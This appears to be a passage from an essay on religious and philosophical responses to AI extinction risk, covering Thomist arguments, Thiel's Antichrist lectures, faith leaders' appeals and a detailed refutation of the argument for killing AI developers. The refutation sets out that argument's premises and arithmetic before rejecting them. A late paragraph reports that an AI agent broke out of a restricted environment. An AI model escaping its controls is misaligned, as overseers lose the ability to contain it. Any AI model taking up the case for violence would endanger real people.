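- **Natural law.** Aquinas thought people could learn God's purposes from the inclinations God gave them, which include having and raising children. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. Extinction would be a collective failure in that duty, and nobody could put it right.
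- **Humility.** For Aquinas, pride means reaching for powers that belong to God, including power over life and death. A species that died because it had overestimated its control of a technology would have been proud on an enormous scale.
- **The value of humanity.** Humans are the only bodily creatures made in God's image. Without them, creation would lose its most valuable part.

Secular arguments often start from the number of lives at stake. Riedener imagines humanity lasting another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each living 100 years, which makes 10^17 future people. Raising the chance of such a future by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a billion lives in expectation. A utilitarian could do the same sum for equally happy digital people. Aquinas's reasons concern human beings in particular, so it is much less clear that digital successors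 would satisfy them.

Riedener leaves that question open. He asks whether a humanity that turned into a non-human AI would have missed its purpose or fulfilled it through its own ingenuity, and whether the universe would have lost its most valuable inhabitants or gained better ones. A Thomist could therefore give benign replacement almost any score, though the duty to continue the species and Pope Leo's insistence that nothing must replace humanity both suggest a low one.

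Riedener then considers reasons to be confident that God will prevent human extinction. God might protect creatures made in his image, or Christ's sacrifice might seem futile if humanity perished two thousand years later. In Genesis, God also promises never again to destroy all life by a flood. Riedener replies that if God permits all the misery people know about, he may permit extinction too. He adds that the Bible contains more visions of a violent end than promises of a long future. The promise in Genesis is also narrower than believers sometimes suggest, since it mentions only a flood.

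His main reply is that Christians who believe God governs everything still stop at red lights and check their brakes. Faith may comfort them whatever happens, but it does not excuse carelessness. This answers a believer who trusts God in a general way. It is less effective against one who claims that God made a specific promise, because nobody thinks God promised to prevent road accidents.

Even a specific promise might depend on human effort. In the Acts of the Apostles, an angel tells Saint Paul during a storm that everyone on his ship will live. When the sailors try to slip away in a boat, Paul warns that the others cannot be saved unless the sailors stay. He believes the promise but still acts to help fulfil it.

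Belief that God would step in removes the danger only if it is completely certain, and few Christians claim such certainty about God's plans. A believer who is 95% sure, and otherwise accepts the odds in the table, should still see a 1.5% chance of extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 120 million deaths, not counting people not yet born. Riedener's colleague Dominic Roser thinks faith justifies giving up some control. Riedener finds this halfway position unstable, and thinks God's existence would call for either full caution or none. A believer might avoid this dilemma by worrying somewhat less while staying just as cautious.

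Developers may reply that they do not intend anyone's death. Aquinas allowed people to cause some harms that they foresee but do not intend, if the act is necessary and the good they seek is proportionate to the harm. Riedener answers that a driver may not speed through a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time, however good the intention. He treats taking care to avoid extinction as a strict duty, so giving more to the poor cannot make up for neglecting it. He also thinks that precautions would sacrifice little of the benefit that dangerous technologies promise. That is plausible for research into asteroid defence or AI safety, but a long ban on advanced AI might delay cures for diseases. Its supporters would have to show that the delay was proportionate to the danger.

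He published his argument as *Human Extinction from a Thomist Perspective* in a book on religion and effective altruism. Another paper, *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, treats preventing extinction as a way of cooperating with God and suggests that Christians could help people feel a moral bond with their distant descendants.

### Beasts and new bodies

Some Christians who expect the world to end look for AI in biblical prophecy. In chapter 13 of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, the world worships a beast. A second beast gives an image of the first the power to speak and has people killed for refusing to worship the image. Everyone must accept a mark on the hand or forehead, without which they cannot buy or sell. A talking image and control over every purchase easily bring AI and digital payments to mind.

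The resemblance is weak evidence that the author foresaw computers. Earlier readers found the mark in barcodes and implanted microchips, and many scholars think the author was writing about the worship of Roman emperors. Whatever the author meant by the mark, believers in Revelation who die rather than accept it are rewarded, and people who accept it face a fate worse than death. A Christian who reasons this way could fear AI that a tyrant controls more than extinction.

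People who welcome advanced AI also tell apocalyptic stories. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in popular robotics books: a sense of not belonging in the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so they can live there in purified bodies. His examples include the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. In their version, bodies limit how fast people learn and how long they live, and technology will let human minds live on as software among superintelligent machines.

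The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for "revelation", and in this older sense it does not mean a disaster. The scholar Domenico Agostini told TribLive that "in the ancient world, apocalyptic is not negative". Jews and Christians under persecution took comfort from apocalyptic writings. In a later book, excerpted in ThePrint, Geraci argues that Hollywood films about the end of the world are wrongly called apocalyptic because they leave out the better world that believers expect to follow.

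Moravec and Kurzweil can therefore describe as salvation an event that a Terran would count as the end of humanity. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* criticises technologists who think this way and expect digital beings to rule a new era as gods to humans. These predictions could still be true despite their resemblance to religion, because whether anyone can upload a mind depends on how brains and computers work. Geraci's comparison is more useful as a warning that someone who expects paradise after an upheaval may be too willing to accept the upheaval.

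Johnson, a scholar of religion at the University of Chicago, thinks reflection on the end of the world is best when it helps people act responsibly now. He wants people to attend to AI's present effects on jobs, information and the environment instead of imagining what superintelligence might do. That is sound advice for anyone paralysed by prophecy, but preparing for a likely danger is also acting responsibly now.

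### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, expects the Antichrist, the deceiver many Christians believe will come before the end of the world, to rule by promising to stop advanced technology. Many Christians suspect instead that the Antichrist would use such technology to rule.

Thiel explained his reasoning in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution. He starts from two novels of the early twentieth century, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist takes over the world. Thiel thinks that both have a hole in the plot, because neither author explains why people would submit. He fills it as follows:

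1. Since 1945, people have had good reason to fear weapons and technologies that could destroy the world.
2. Someone who wanted to remove that danger completely would have to stop dangerous research everywhere. For AI, this might mean monitoring "every keystroke".
3. Only a world government could do that, and it would have no outside rival to check it and no foreign country to which people could escape.
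4. A would-be tyrant could therefore gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon, the final battle, and offering peace and safety.

Thiel accepts that the technologies are dangerous. He thinks people should worry about both extinction and world government, but more about world government because so few people worry about it. He also argues that a society that stopped growing would become poorer in spirit and more authoritarian, as people fought over a fixed amount of wealth.

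He was blunter in four lectures in San Francisco in 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he said that in this century the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Thiel thinks they are helping to build institutions that a future tyrant could use, but does not accuse them of knowingly serving evil.

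Thiel's political argument can be separated from the prophecy and deserves a serious answer. A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, and the table above leaves it out. The campaigner who fears only loss of control scored a guaranteed ban at 70 and going ahead at 58. If the campaigner scored a permanent dictatorship at zero, the ban would score lower than going ahead once its chance of causing one passed about 17%.

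But governments can restrict a technology without merging into a single government. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors check reactors in many countries. Inspectors could likewise check the large data centres where companies train the most powerful models. Thiel's worry would be more justified if dangerous systems became cheap enough to train at home, because enforcement might then require the kind of surveillance he describes.

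Tyranny could also arise without a ban. Reason notes that the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use Palantir's own surveillance technology. A government or company that controlled a superintelligence might dominate the world without a treaty.

The prophecy adds little to the argument and makes it harder to discuss. On Thiel's account, anyone who warned of a real danger would look much like a servant of the Antichrist, so the resemblance cannot show whether the warning is true. Lichtenberg objects that people cannot debate regulation in good faith once one side has cast the other as soldiers of an evil power. He also points out that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses, though he does not conclude that Thiel is insincere. Thiel's financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it cannot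 show that the argument is wrong.

Thiel's use of scripture is also open to dispute. In Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, something holds back the "man of lawlessness" until the appointed time. Thiel considers the United States a natural candidate both for this restraining power and for the Antichrist's world state. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife replies that Paul never says what the restraining power is, which leaves readers free to identify it according to their own politics.

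In March 2026 Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the pope on AI, called Thiel's activity "a prolonged act of heresy" against the liberal consensus, according to Reuters' *Thiel's secretive Rome conference draws Church attention* (2026). In July Thiel and Sam Wolfe published an essay in the religious journal First Things, which Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) reproduces at length in translation. The essay portrays Pope Benedict XVI as privately believing that he was living at the end of time. Thiel thinks Benedict saw signs of the Antichrist in Hans Küng, a liberal Catholic theologian who hoped that a shared ethic among religions would bring world peace.

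### What faith leaders have asked for

Most religious leaders who have spoken publicly about superintelligence have borrowed the argument about loss of control and added reasons of their own. They have not predicted a date for the apocalypse or opposed all AI.

On May 21, 2025, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent President Trump an open letter, which other Christians also signed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), they call for the rapid development of AI tools for medicine and other practical uses, but reject "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They propose an advisory council including people of faith and ethicists. They treat providence as a reason to act rather than relax, telling Trump that it has placed him in a position to guide AI.

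A secular campaigner could have made the request about control. In *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Perrigo reports that representatives of the Future of Life Institute shared the letter with journalists, and sees this as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups. The signatories add their own concern about the spiritual meaning of creating an intelligence that surpasses humans, and warn against a world in which nobody needs to work.

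The signatories also insist that the United States must win the AI race, and they want development to accelerate responsibly. Their position is consistent if the race is to build useful tools. If the race is to build superintelligence first, they are asking Trump to win it and also to stop before building superintelligence. They do not say what he should do if a rival refuses to stop.

In *God, Humanity and AI*, an article in the Seventh-day Adventist magazine *Liberty*, Jones (2025) is more pessimistic about control. He believes that superhuman autonomous systems would be inherently uncontrollable, and fears that people will gradually hand power to machines even without a sudden takeover. He proposes licensing, safety standards and legal liability for companies.

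The religious part of his argument concerns who or what people will follow. He warns that persuasive AI could lead believers astray in ways that resemble "the figures of apocalyptic prophecy" more than the golden calf. He also fears for religious freedom if an "atheistic elite" controls such systems, or if nobody does. These concerns suit a magazine about religious liberty, and Adventists have long read Revelation 13 as a warning about governments that compel worship. But a devout elite with the same power could threaten religious minorities just as badly, so the concentration of power is a better reason for alarm than the beliefs of those who hold it.

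Jones also reports that several religious groups helped to defeat a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. When the idea of overriding those laws returned, faith leaders opposed it in a November 24 letter to the leaders of Congress, which the US advocacy group ARI (2025) published. In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's political allies, including Steve Bannon, called for more direct controls, urging him to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

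In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Benanti calls it morally unacceptable to build uncontrollable systems or to delegate critical decisions to them. He would allow superintelligence only with clear public consent and a verified scientific consensus that it can be built safely. These conditions match those in the Future of Life Institute's statement almost exactly. He also wants binding international treaties with independent oversight.

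His other demands would apply even to a perfectly obedient machine. He wants people, never AI, to decide whether to kill someone or take away their liberty, because delegating the decision would strip it of its moral weight. He wants a right to live free of AI. He also holds that AI systems must never have rights, since he thinks only humans have moral agency and doubts that computation can produce experience.

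Readers who replied to Benanti's article accepted much of it but warned that people who assume a machine without a soul must lack some ability, such as creativity, may underestimate how dangerous it could become. They also warned that if he is wrong about whether machines can have experiences, permanently refusing them rights could condemn digital minds to mistreatment. Someone who judged outcomes only by how much digital minds suffer might see Benanti's obedient, rightless AI as the worst result in the table. His argument for human control of lethal decisions avoids both problems because it depends on what people owe one another.

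Pope Leo XIV asks for AI to be "disarmed". When he presented *Magnifica Humanitas* at the Vatican on May 25, 2026, he said he had chosen the strong word deliberately to attract attention and awaken consciences, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a Catholic News Service story. He acknowledged AI's benefits, so he was not asking people to abolish it. He spoke of fears about autonomous weapons and future generations, and urged people to act before a fast-growing technology weakens their relationships, critical thinking and peace.

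Some of these fears overlap with the argument about loss of control, but Leo's idea of catastrophe is broader. He worries about inequality and about a few companies gaining power over everyone else. Both could get worse even if the machines did exactly what their owners wanted. In the table, his position is closest to that of the person who fears losing what makes life human. He said the Church has no technical answers to offer and does not want to displace experts. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the same event and asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", because ambition, competition and financial pressure influence the people who build AI.

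Thiel attacked the encyclical at the Aspen Ideas Festival on June 30. According to the National Catholic Reporter, he argued that American policymakers might heed Leo's call for regulation while China's leaders ignored it, so Leo was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists". Apart from the insult, this is a common objection to one-sided restraint, and the evangelicals who told Trump that he must win the race would take it seriously. Benanti's binding treaties would address the objection by restraining both countries, but Thiel counts worldwide treaties among the institutions that prepare the way for the Antichrist. Together, his objections rule out both national and worldwide limits on AI, regardless of how dangerous it is.

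## The argument that killing AI developers would defend humanity

Anyone who accepted Thiel's objections to every limit on AI and expected AI to kill everyone might conclude that only force could stop it. In his 2008 paper on the artilect war, de Garis predicted that the Terrans would reach this conclusion. He was not recommending force, and as a builder of artificial brains he would have been one of their targets.

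### A first strike that the other side expects

De Garis's Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than let artilects wipe out billions of human beings. They have to act before artilects and advanced Cyborgs exist, because after that humans will lose any fight with them. De Garis expects the violence to begin with assassinations and sabotage and to end with Terrans seizing a world government and attempting a purge.

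Whether a strike would save more lives than it took depends largely on whether it started a war. Without a war, a strike that killed 5 million people in a world of 8 billion would save more lives than it took if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 1,600. But de Garis adds that the Cosmists will read the Terrans' arguments, arm themselves and hit back quickly, and that the resulting war will kill billions. If a strike lowered the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points, it would save an expected 800 million lives. If it also carried a 25% chance of starting a war that killed 4 billion, the expected death toll from war would be a billion, and the strike would fail the Terrans' own test. De Garis thinks the chance of war is much higher than 25%.

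His figure of billions is little more than a guess. He takes the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million) and extends the trend to the late twenty-first century, although no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. Even with far fewer lives at stake, a first strike can backfire if the other side sees it coming. The American economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder and a burglar who both have guns. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he expects the other to. In the same way, a Terran who announces that time is running out gives Cosmists a reason to hurry.

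### Five premises

A smaller version of the argument, about killing particular developers, circulates today mostly as a taunt. According to *You can't trust violence*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, people who worry about extinction have solidly opposed violence, but others keep telling them that if they really believed their warnings, they would be attacking AI companies. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, mocks the taunt's underlying inference that a belief must be false if someone could use it to argue for violence. Whether a machine could kill everyone does not depend on how people would behave if they believed it could. The taunt still needs a direct answer, because a frightened person may take it seriously.

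Philosophers discuss such cases under the heading of *defensive harm*, which is harm done to someone in order to stop a threat that he or she poses to others. In their terms, the argument has five premises:

1. AI developers pose an unjust lethal threat to everyone else.
2. The developers have *liability to harm*: they have so acted that harming them in defence would not be a wrong.
3. Killing them would lessen the threat.
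4. Nothing milder would do.
5. The harm would be proportionate.

These premises resemble the conditions for liability that the American philosopher Jeff McMahan set out in *Killing in War* (2009). As Victor Tadros lists them in *Duty and Liability* (2012), the threat must be of wrongful harm, the person must be responsible for creating it, and killing the person must be necessary and proportionate. The argument about developers depends on all five of its premises, and also on the assumption that a private citizen has the authority to act on them.

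### The threat

Among the grounds for opposing AI, only the fear of losing control clearly involves a lethal threat. A Terran who fears that machines will peacefully replace humanity has no killing to prevent. A believer who thinks that engineers are usurping God's role objects to an offence against God, not to an attack on other people.

Someone who fears for digital minds wants to protect victims that do not exist yet and would owe their existence to the developers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a proposal by Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich under which people could be liable for acting impermissibly even if they wronged no one, as when they create someone who has a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed. A critic of digital minds might build on that idea, but it would fall far short of justifying killing an engineer over suffering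 that nobody knows how to detect.

The first premise is not absurd to people who fear loss of control. A company that imposed a 1% chance of death on 8 billion people without asking them would be responsible for 80 million expected deaths. Many developers would agree that this would be wrong but deny that the chance is anywhere near 1%.

But a developer differs from a gunman taking aim because any deaths would depend on further discoveries, on decisions by thousands of other people and on what a future machine did. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) asks whether someone can become liable to be killed merely by intending or preparing to kill an innocent person later. He leaves the question open, and AI developers do not intend to kill anyone.

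McMahan's account also makes uncertainty a serious problem for the attacker. In one of his examples, a man's car breaks down at night and he knocks on the door of the nearest house. The terrified resident mistakes him for his identical twin, an escaped murderer, and lunges at him with a knife. She is acting reasonably given what she knows, but the visitor threatens nobody. McMahan holds that liability depends on the facts, so the resident is liable, and the visitor may kill her if he has no other way to survive.

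Someone who killed a developer whose AI would have been harmless would be in the resident's position, but with less excuse, because he would have had time to think. He would be the unjust threat, and anyone could rightly stop him. To be sure that the developer was the liable one, he would already need to know how AI will turn out, which experts dispute.

### Who is liable

McMahan distinguishes liability from desert. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when it saves nobody. Liability matters only when harming the person would avert a threat. The argument therefore cannot justify punishing developers, however reckless they have been.

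In McMahan's view, people become liable, even if they are not to blame, when they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm and their action has no objective justification. He was not writing about AI, but he tests the idea on several cases that have rough counterparts in the AI industry.

| Person in McMahan's example | Liable? | Reason | Rough counterpart in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
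| A careful driver whose car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian | Yes | He chose an activity that he knew carried a small risk to others | An engineer who takes every precaution |
| An official whose legal arguments allow others to practise torture | Yes | His arguments help to cause what the torturers do | An executive or lobbyist who never touches a model |
| A man whose phone a villain has secretly connected to a bomb | No | He could not have foreseen any danger | A novelist whose books a company used for training without asking |
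| The mother of a murderer | No | Having a child does not cause the child's later acts in the right way | The parents of an AI researcher |

Many philosophers reject McMahan's verdict on the driver. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a rival view on which only blameworthy people are liable, so an engineer who sincerely and reasonably believed her work was safe would not be. Jonathan Quong's test is whether a person treats others as if they lacked rights they actually have. A developer who admits that people have a right not to be endangered, but thinks that curing diseases outweighs the risk, might not be liable under this test even if she is mistaken. David Clark considers such cases a flaw in the test. An attacker who relies on the second premise has to assume that McMahan is right and these rival views are wrong.

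Even on McMahan's account, people whose actions are objectively justified are not liable to defensive harm. Some people at AI companies work on making the systems safer, and if their work lowers the overall risk, they are not liable. An attacker would find it hard to identify them from outside, and might kill the person who would have prevented the disaster.

The class of liable people also grows. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, gives the example of a gunsmith who legally sells a weapon to a man who then uses it to attack his former boss. The gunsmith did not know his plan, but she knew that people sometimes misuse guns, so she is minimally responsible under McMahan's theory. In wartime, the same reasoning applies to the cooks and mechanics who make up much of an aircraft carrier's crew of more than 5,500. It also applies to taxpayers, voters and the teacher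 who taught a gunner mathematics.

In the AI industry, this reasoning would apply to data centre staff, chipmakers, investors, and perhaps everyone whose pension fund holds the shares. Customers who have read the warnings and still pay for a chatbot help fund the next model, and they can foresee the danger at least as well as the gunsmith could. The reasoning would therefore also apply to any attacker who had ever paid for a chatbot.

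Lazar presents this as a dilemma. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone a permissible target, almost everyone in a modern country is one. If the standard is higher, many soldiers on the unjust side escape liability too, because they reasonably believed what their governments told them, and their opponents cannot check each soldier's beliefs before firing. AI engineers have weaker excuses than conscripts, since they have time to study the question and can resign without risking their lives. But experts disagree about AI at least as much as they do about the justice of wars, and an attacker cannot examine every engineer's reasons either.

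McMahan has two replies to the charge that his theory exposes civilians to attack. First, he says that liability comes in degrees, so people who are only slightly responsible are liable only to slight harms. This would protect the chatbot's customers, but he also thinks a very small difference in responsibility can be decisive when the threat is grave enough, and no threat is graver than extinction. Second, he says that killing civilians almost never achieves anything. This is a good reason to spare the customers, and it may apply equally to the developers.

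A defender could limit the argument to the people most responsible, presumably a handful of executives, but killing them would make little difference because a company can appoint a new executive within days. A group large enough to make a difference would have to include thousands of engineers, and the reasons for including them would also apply to people whom nobody thinks it is permissible to kill.

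### Whether anyone is irreplaceable

Yudkowsky argues against the third premise by pointing to how the industry works. If the head of a major laboratory decided that superintelligence was too dangerous and tried to close the laboratory, its owners would replace him. If the owners closed it, their researchers would go to competitors. If a government ruined one company, the others would buy the chips it could no longer use. Progress does not depend on any one researcher either. If the person about to make the next discovery died, someone else would make a different one a few months later.

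He adds that partial success is worth much less here than in most campaigns. Stopping one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air for good, but shutting down 5% of AI research would, in his view, only delay everyone's death slightly. The delay would be less than 5%, because much research has to happen in sequence. An AI built in another country would be just as dangerous to everyone.

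Yudkowsky compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, to show that desperation does not make an act useful. A reader objected that the comparison misses the attacker's reasoning. Puppies do not cause cancer, but an executive has some influence on the race to build AI, so the attacker believes that killing him will gain time. The reader suggested comparing the attacker instead to someone who kills smokers to stop his daughter's cancer from coming back. Smoking does cause cancer, but killing smokers does nothing for his daughter.

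The objection exposes a gap, because people are seldom perfectly replaceable. Yudkowsky allows that losing a researcher might delay a discovery by a few months. Individuals can also change a company's direction, but so can their successors. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on the same forum as the essay about taunts, predicts that a crisis would promote leaders who are comfortable with secrecy, confrontation and quick decisions. An attacker would be replacing a known executive with an unknown one, who would take over in conditions that favour recklessness.

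### Eight thousand expected lives

Replaceability shows that the benefit of a killing would be small. It does not follow that the benefit would be too small to matter, because the population at risk is so large. If an act lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected gain with 8 billion people alive would be:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives

Someone who judges acts only by expected lives saved might accept one death to save an expected 8,000 people. Arguing that the effect on the risk is tiny would not persuade that person. The argument for killing depends on whether violence lowers the risk at all or raises it, and on whether some acts are wrong regardless of how many lives they are expected to save.

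The same multiplication applies to harm. An act that raised the risk by one in a million would cost 8,000 expected lives on top of the victim's. *Rejecting Violence* gives many ways in which this could happen:

- Laboratories that feared attack would classify their research, cancel outside audits and treat worried employees as security threats, so fewer people would notice a dangerous system in time.
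- Governments would move decisions about AI from public hearings to defence agencies.
- Leaders who felt personally threatened might speed up, hoping that a technological lead would protect them.
- China's government, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, would probably refuse to deal with a movement associated with it, and this could end any hope of an agreement with the United States.

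De Garis expects a similar hardening, and writes that assassinations would force the Cosmists to strengthen their resolve.

The possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. Because developers are replaceable, killing one cannot achieve much, but a killing that wrecked an international agreement could destroy the best chance of safety. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a killing lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by one in a thousand by wrecking an agreement. In a population of eight billion, the expected gain is 7,200 lives and the expected loss is 800,000. These probabilities are invented, but to expect a net gain, someone would have to be nearly certain that the killing would not backfire.

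*Rejecting Violence* also responds to the view that humanity is almost certainly doomed and so has nothing to lose. It argues that a rise in the chance of extinction from 98% to 99% would mean 80 million more expected deaths, and that there could be outcomes worse than extinction.

Most of these predictions are plausible guesses offered without evidence, and one looks exaggerated. According to the post, a single act of violence would probably brand the whole safety movement as extremist permanently. Somebody attacked an AI executive's home in 2026, yet candidates who favoured AI regulation still did well in that November's elections. The movement's leaders had condemned violence loudly, which may have limited the damage. Yudkowsky wrote after the attack that he thought it had harmed his cause, and nobody has shown that it slowed AI development.

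A person who cares only about the sum could also drop the claim that developers are liable and call the killing a *lesser evil*. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this kind of justification with a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. That person has done nothing to lose his right to life, so the good has to be much greater than the harm. McMahan accepts that preventing a disaster might sometimes justify killing an innocent person. But according to Lazar, McMahan considers the right against intentional killing nearly absolute and thinks that even a war is unlikely to override it.

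Some people hold that intentionally killing the innocent is always wrong, however many lives it might be expected to save. Someone less strict, who would kill one person if that were certain to save a million, can still refuse to kill for a one-in-a-million chance. If so small a chance were enough, it could justify killing almost anyone, since almost anyone's death might change the risk by that much. A person who believed that campaigners for a ban were leading the world into the permanent dictatorship Thiel warns of could use the same reasoning to justify killing a campaigner.

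A further problem is that if killing a developer were justified only as a lesser evil, the developer could also be justified in killing the attacker. In McMahan's case of the *tactical bomber*, a pilot in a just war is about to destroy an enemy military site, knowing that the blast will also kill civilians across a neutral border. His mission is justified, but the civilians have done nothing to become liable to attack, so McMahan thinks they may shoot him down. The pilot is not liable either, so he may fire on them first. Both sides in de Garis's war could likewise be fighting with moral permission.

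### A thousand people deciding alone

Many people will reason through the five premises, and some of them will make mistakes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone. If each relies on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group, because only one person has to overestimate its value.

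Suppose that killing developers would make matters worse, and that 1,000 people are considering it, each with an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to act. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%, so at least one is almost certain to act, and on average ten will. To keep the chance of any attack below 1%, each person's chance of error would have to be no more than about one in 100,000.

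Real people do not decide independently, because they read the same arguments and talk to one another. If all 1,000 always made the same decision, the chance of any attack would fall back to 1%, but any attack would involve all of them. Because people influence one another, one clear condemnation from a respected figure in a movement can also lower many people's chance of error at once.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner often pays too much because the highest estimate of an item's value is likely to be too high. Similarly, if only one person among thousands who are equally worried thinks a killing would help, that person has probably overestimated the benefit. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position defer to some extent to the group. The people most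 worried about extinction oppose violence almost unanimously.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without waiting for society's consent. An employee who reveals that her company has hidden a danger is one example. Others can check her claim and ignore it if she is wrong, whereas nobody can reverse a mistaken killing.

The unilateralist's curse also affects developers. If ten companies could build superintelligence and nine judged it too dangerous, the most optimistic one would go ahead. This is a good argument for rules that bind every company, but it doesn't justify an attack, which would be another reckless private decision.

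### Last resort in late 2026

The fourth premise is that no less harmful means would work. Even a person who is liable to some harm still has a claim to have defenders use the least harmful means available. Lazar illustrates how this works in McMahan's theory with a thief who is trying to steal a woman's vase. She could break a bottle over his head, which would certainly stop him, or kick him in the shins, which would hurt him less but might fail. She may use the bottle if he is to blame for what he is doing, but she should settle for the kick if he is only minimally responsible.

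An attacker might say that because executives are to blame, he may choose the surest method of stopping AI. But killing a developer is not the surest method, and it does the most harm. A peaceful campaign is the better choice even if it might fail, as long as it has a better chance of working than killing, which would probably do nothing or make things worse.

Lawful campaigns had successes in late 2026. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections, and voter opposition to data centres helped to shape important races (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that political action committees favouring AI safety or regulation spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million from industry-aligned committees, and that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue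 tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

Voters may not have been thinking about extinction, since a town can reject a data centre because of its electricity bills. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that 56% of voters in one poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. They consider AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. The elections also bind only one country, and Yudkowsky thinks that nothing short of a worldwide ban will work. Still, the elections show that people who want to restrain AI can win power without hurting anyone.

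On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive and its president proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that developers be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that did not comply, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They reported that an AI agent had broken out of a restricted environment and that OpenAI had paused work on its strongest models in September in response. On the same day, the head of Anthropic called for a "speed limit" on AI development and said that his company was delaying work on its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

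There are good reasons to be sceptical of these promises. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the two executives also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". One of them had joined his wife in giving $25 million to a campaign network that, by Gage's account, thinks regulation entrenches established companies and helps China. Voluntary limits may collapse as soon as a competitor ignores them. But even if the proposals are inadequate, an attacker would still have to show that every peaceful route had closed, when voters had just elected a Congress likelier to regulate AI and two leading developers had asked for limits.

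De Garis's deadline offers a possible reply, since waiting for Congress might take too long. McMahan, in *Individual Liability in War*, considers a subordinate whose superior will kill him if he refuses an unjust order. Until he refuses, the threat is only conditional. The subordinate may not kill the superior first if he could refuse and still have nearly as good a chance of defending himself. The danger from AI is also conditional, because a law, a treaty or a failed safety test might stop the developers. There is an exception when waiting would ruin the defence, but it applies only if the defence would otherwise have worked.

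A first strike is also hard to reconcile with a last resort. The case for striking first is stronger the earlier one acts, before the other side grows strong, whereas a last resort comes after everything milder has failed. A person who always believes that time is running out will always have a reason to skip the milder steps. As Yudkowsky writes, "Even if you offer your soul to the Devil, the Devil is not buying"; the failure of every peaceful method would not make violence work.

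### One life against eight billion

The fifth premise should be judged by weighing the victim's death against the good that this killing would do. It may look like the easiest premise to grant if the death is weighed against the survival of humanity instead, but the size of a danger doesn't justify a killing that fails to reduce it. A man whose house is on fire cannot justify shooting a neighbour by pointing out how much the house is worth. If the killing leaves the risk of extinction unchanged, it has no benefit to offset the death, and if it raises the risk, that increase is a greater harm than the death itself.

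Whether a defensive killing is proportionate also depends on how responsible the person killed is for the threat. McMahan thinks that when someone is not to blame for a threat, the person in danger may have to accept part of the harm rather than put it all on him. A pedestrian who could stop the careful driver by injuring him, while suffering only a minor injury herself, might wrong him by killing him instead. Hundreds of thousands of people have helped to develop AI, and most of them have contributed very little. An attacker who killed one of them would make that person alone suffer for a danger that all of them created.

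If killing one developer did not change the course of AI development, an attacker who still believed the other premises would have the same reason to kill the next, and then the engineers who replaced them. His original comparison of one life against 8 billion would no longer be accurate after the second killing. De Garis's Terrans follow the same reasoning until they are planning to kill millions, without counting the people who would die when the Cosmists fought back.

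## What attackers have said in their own defence

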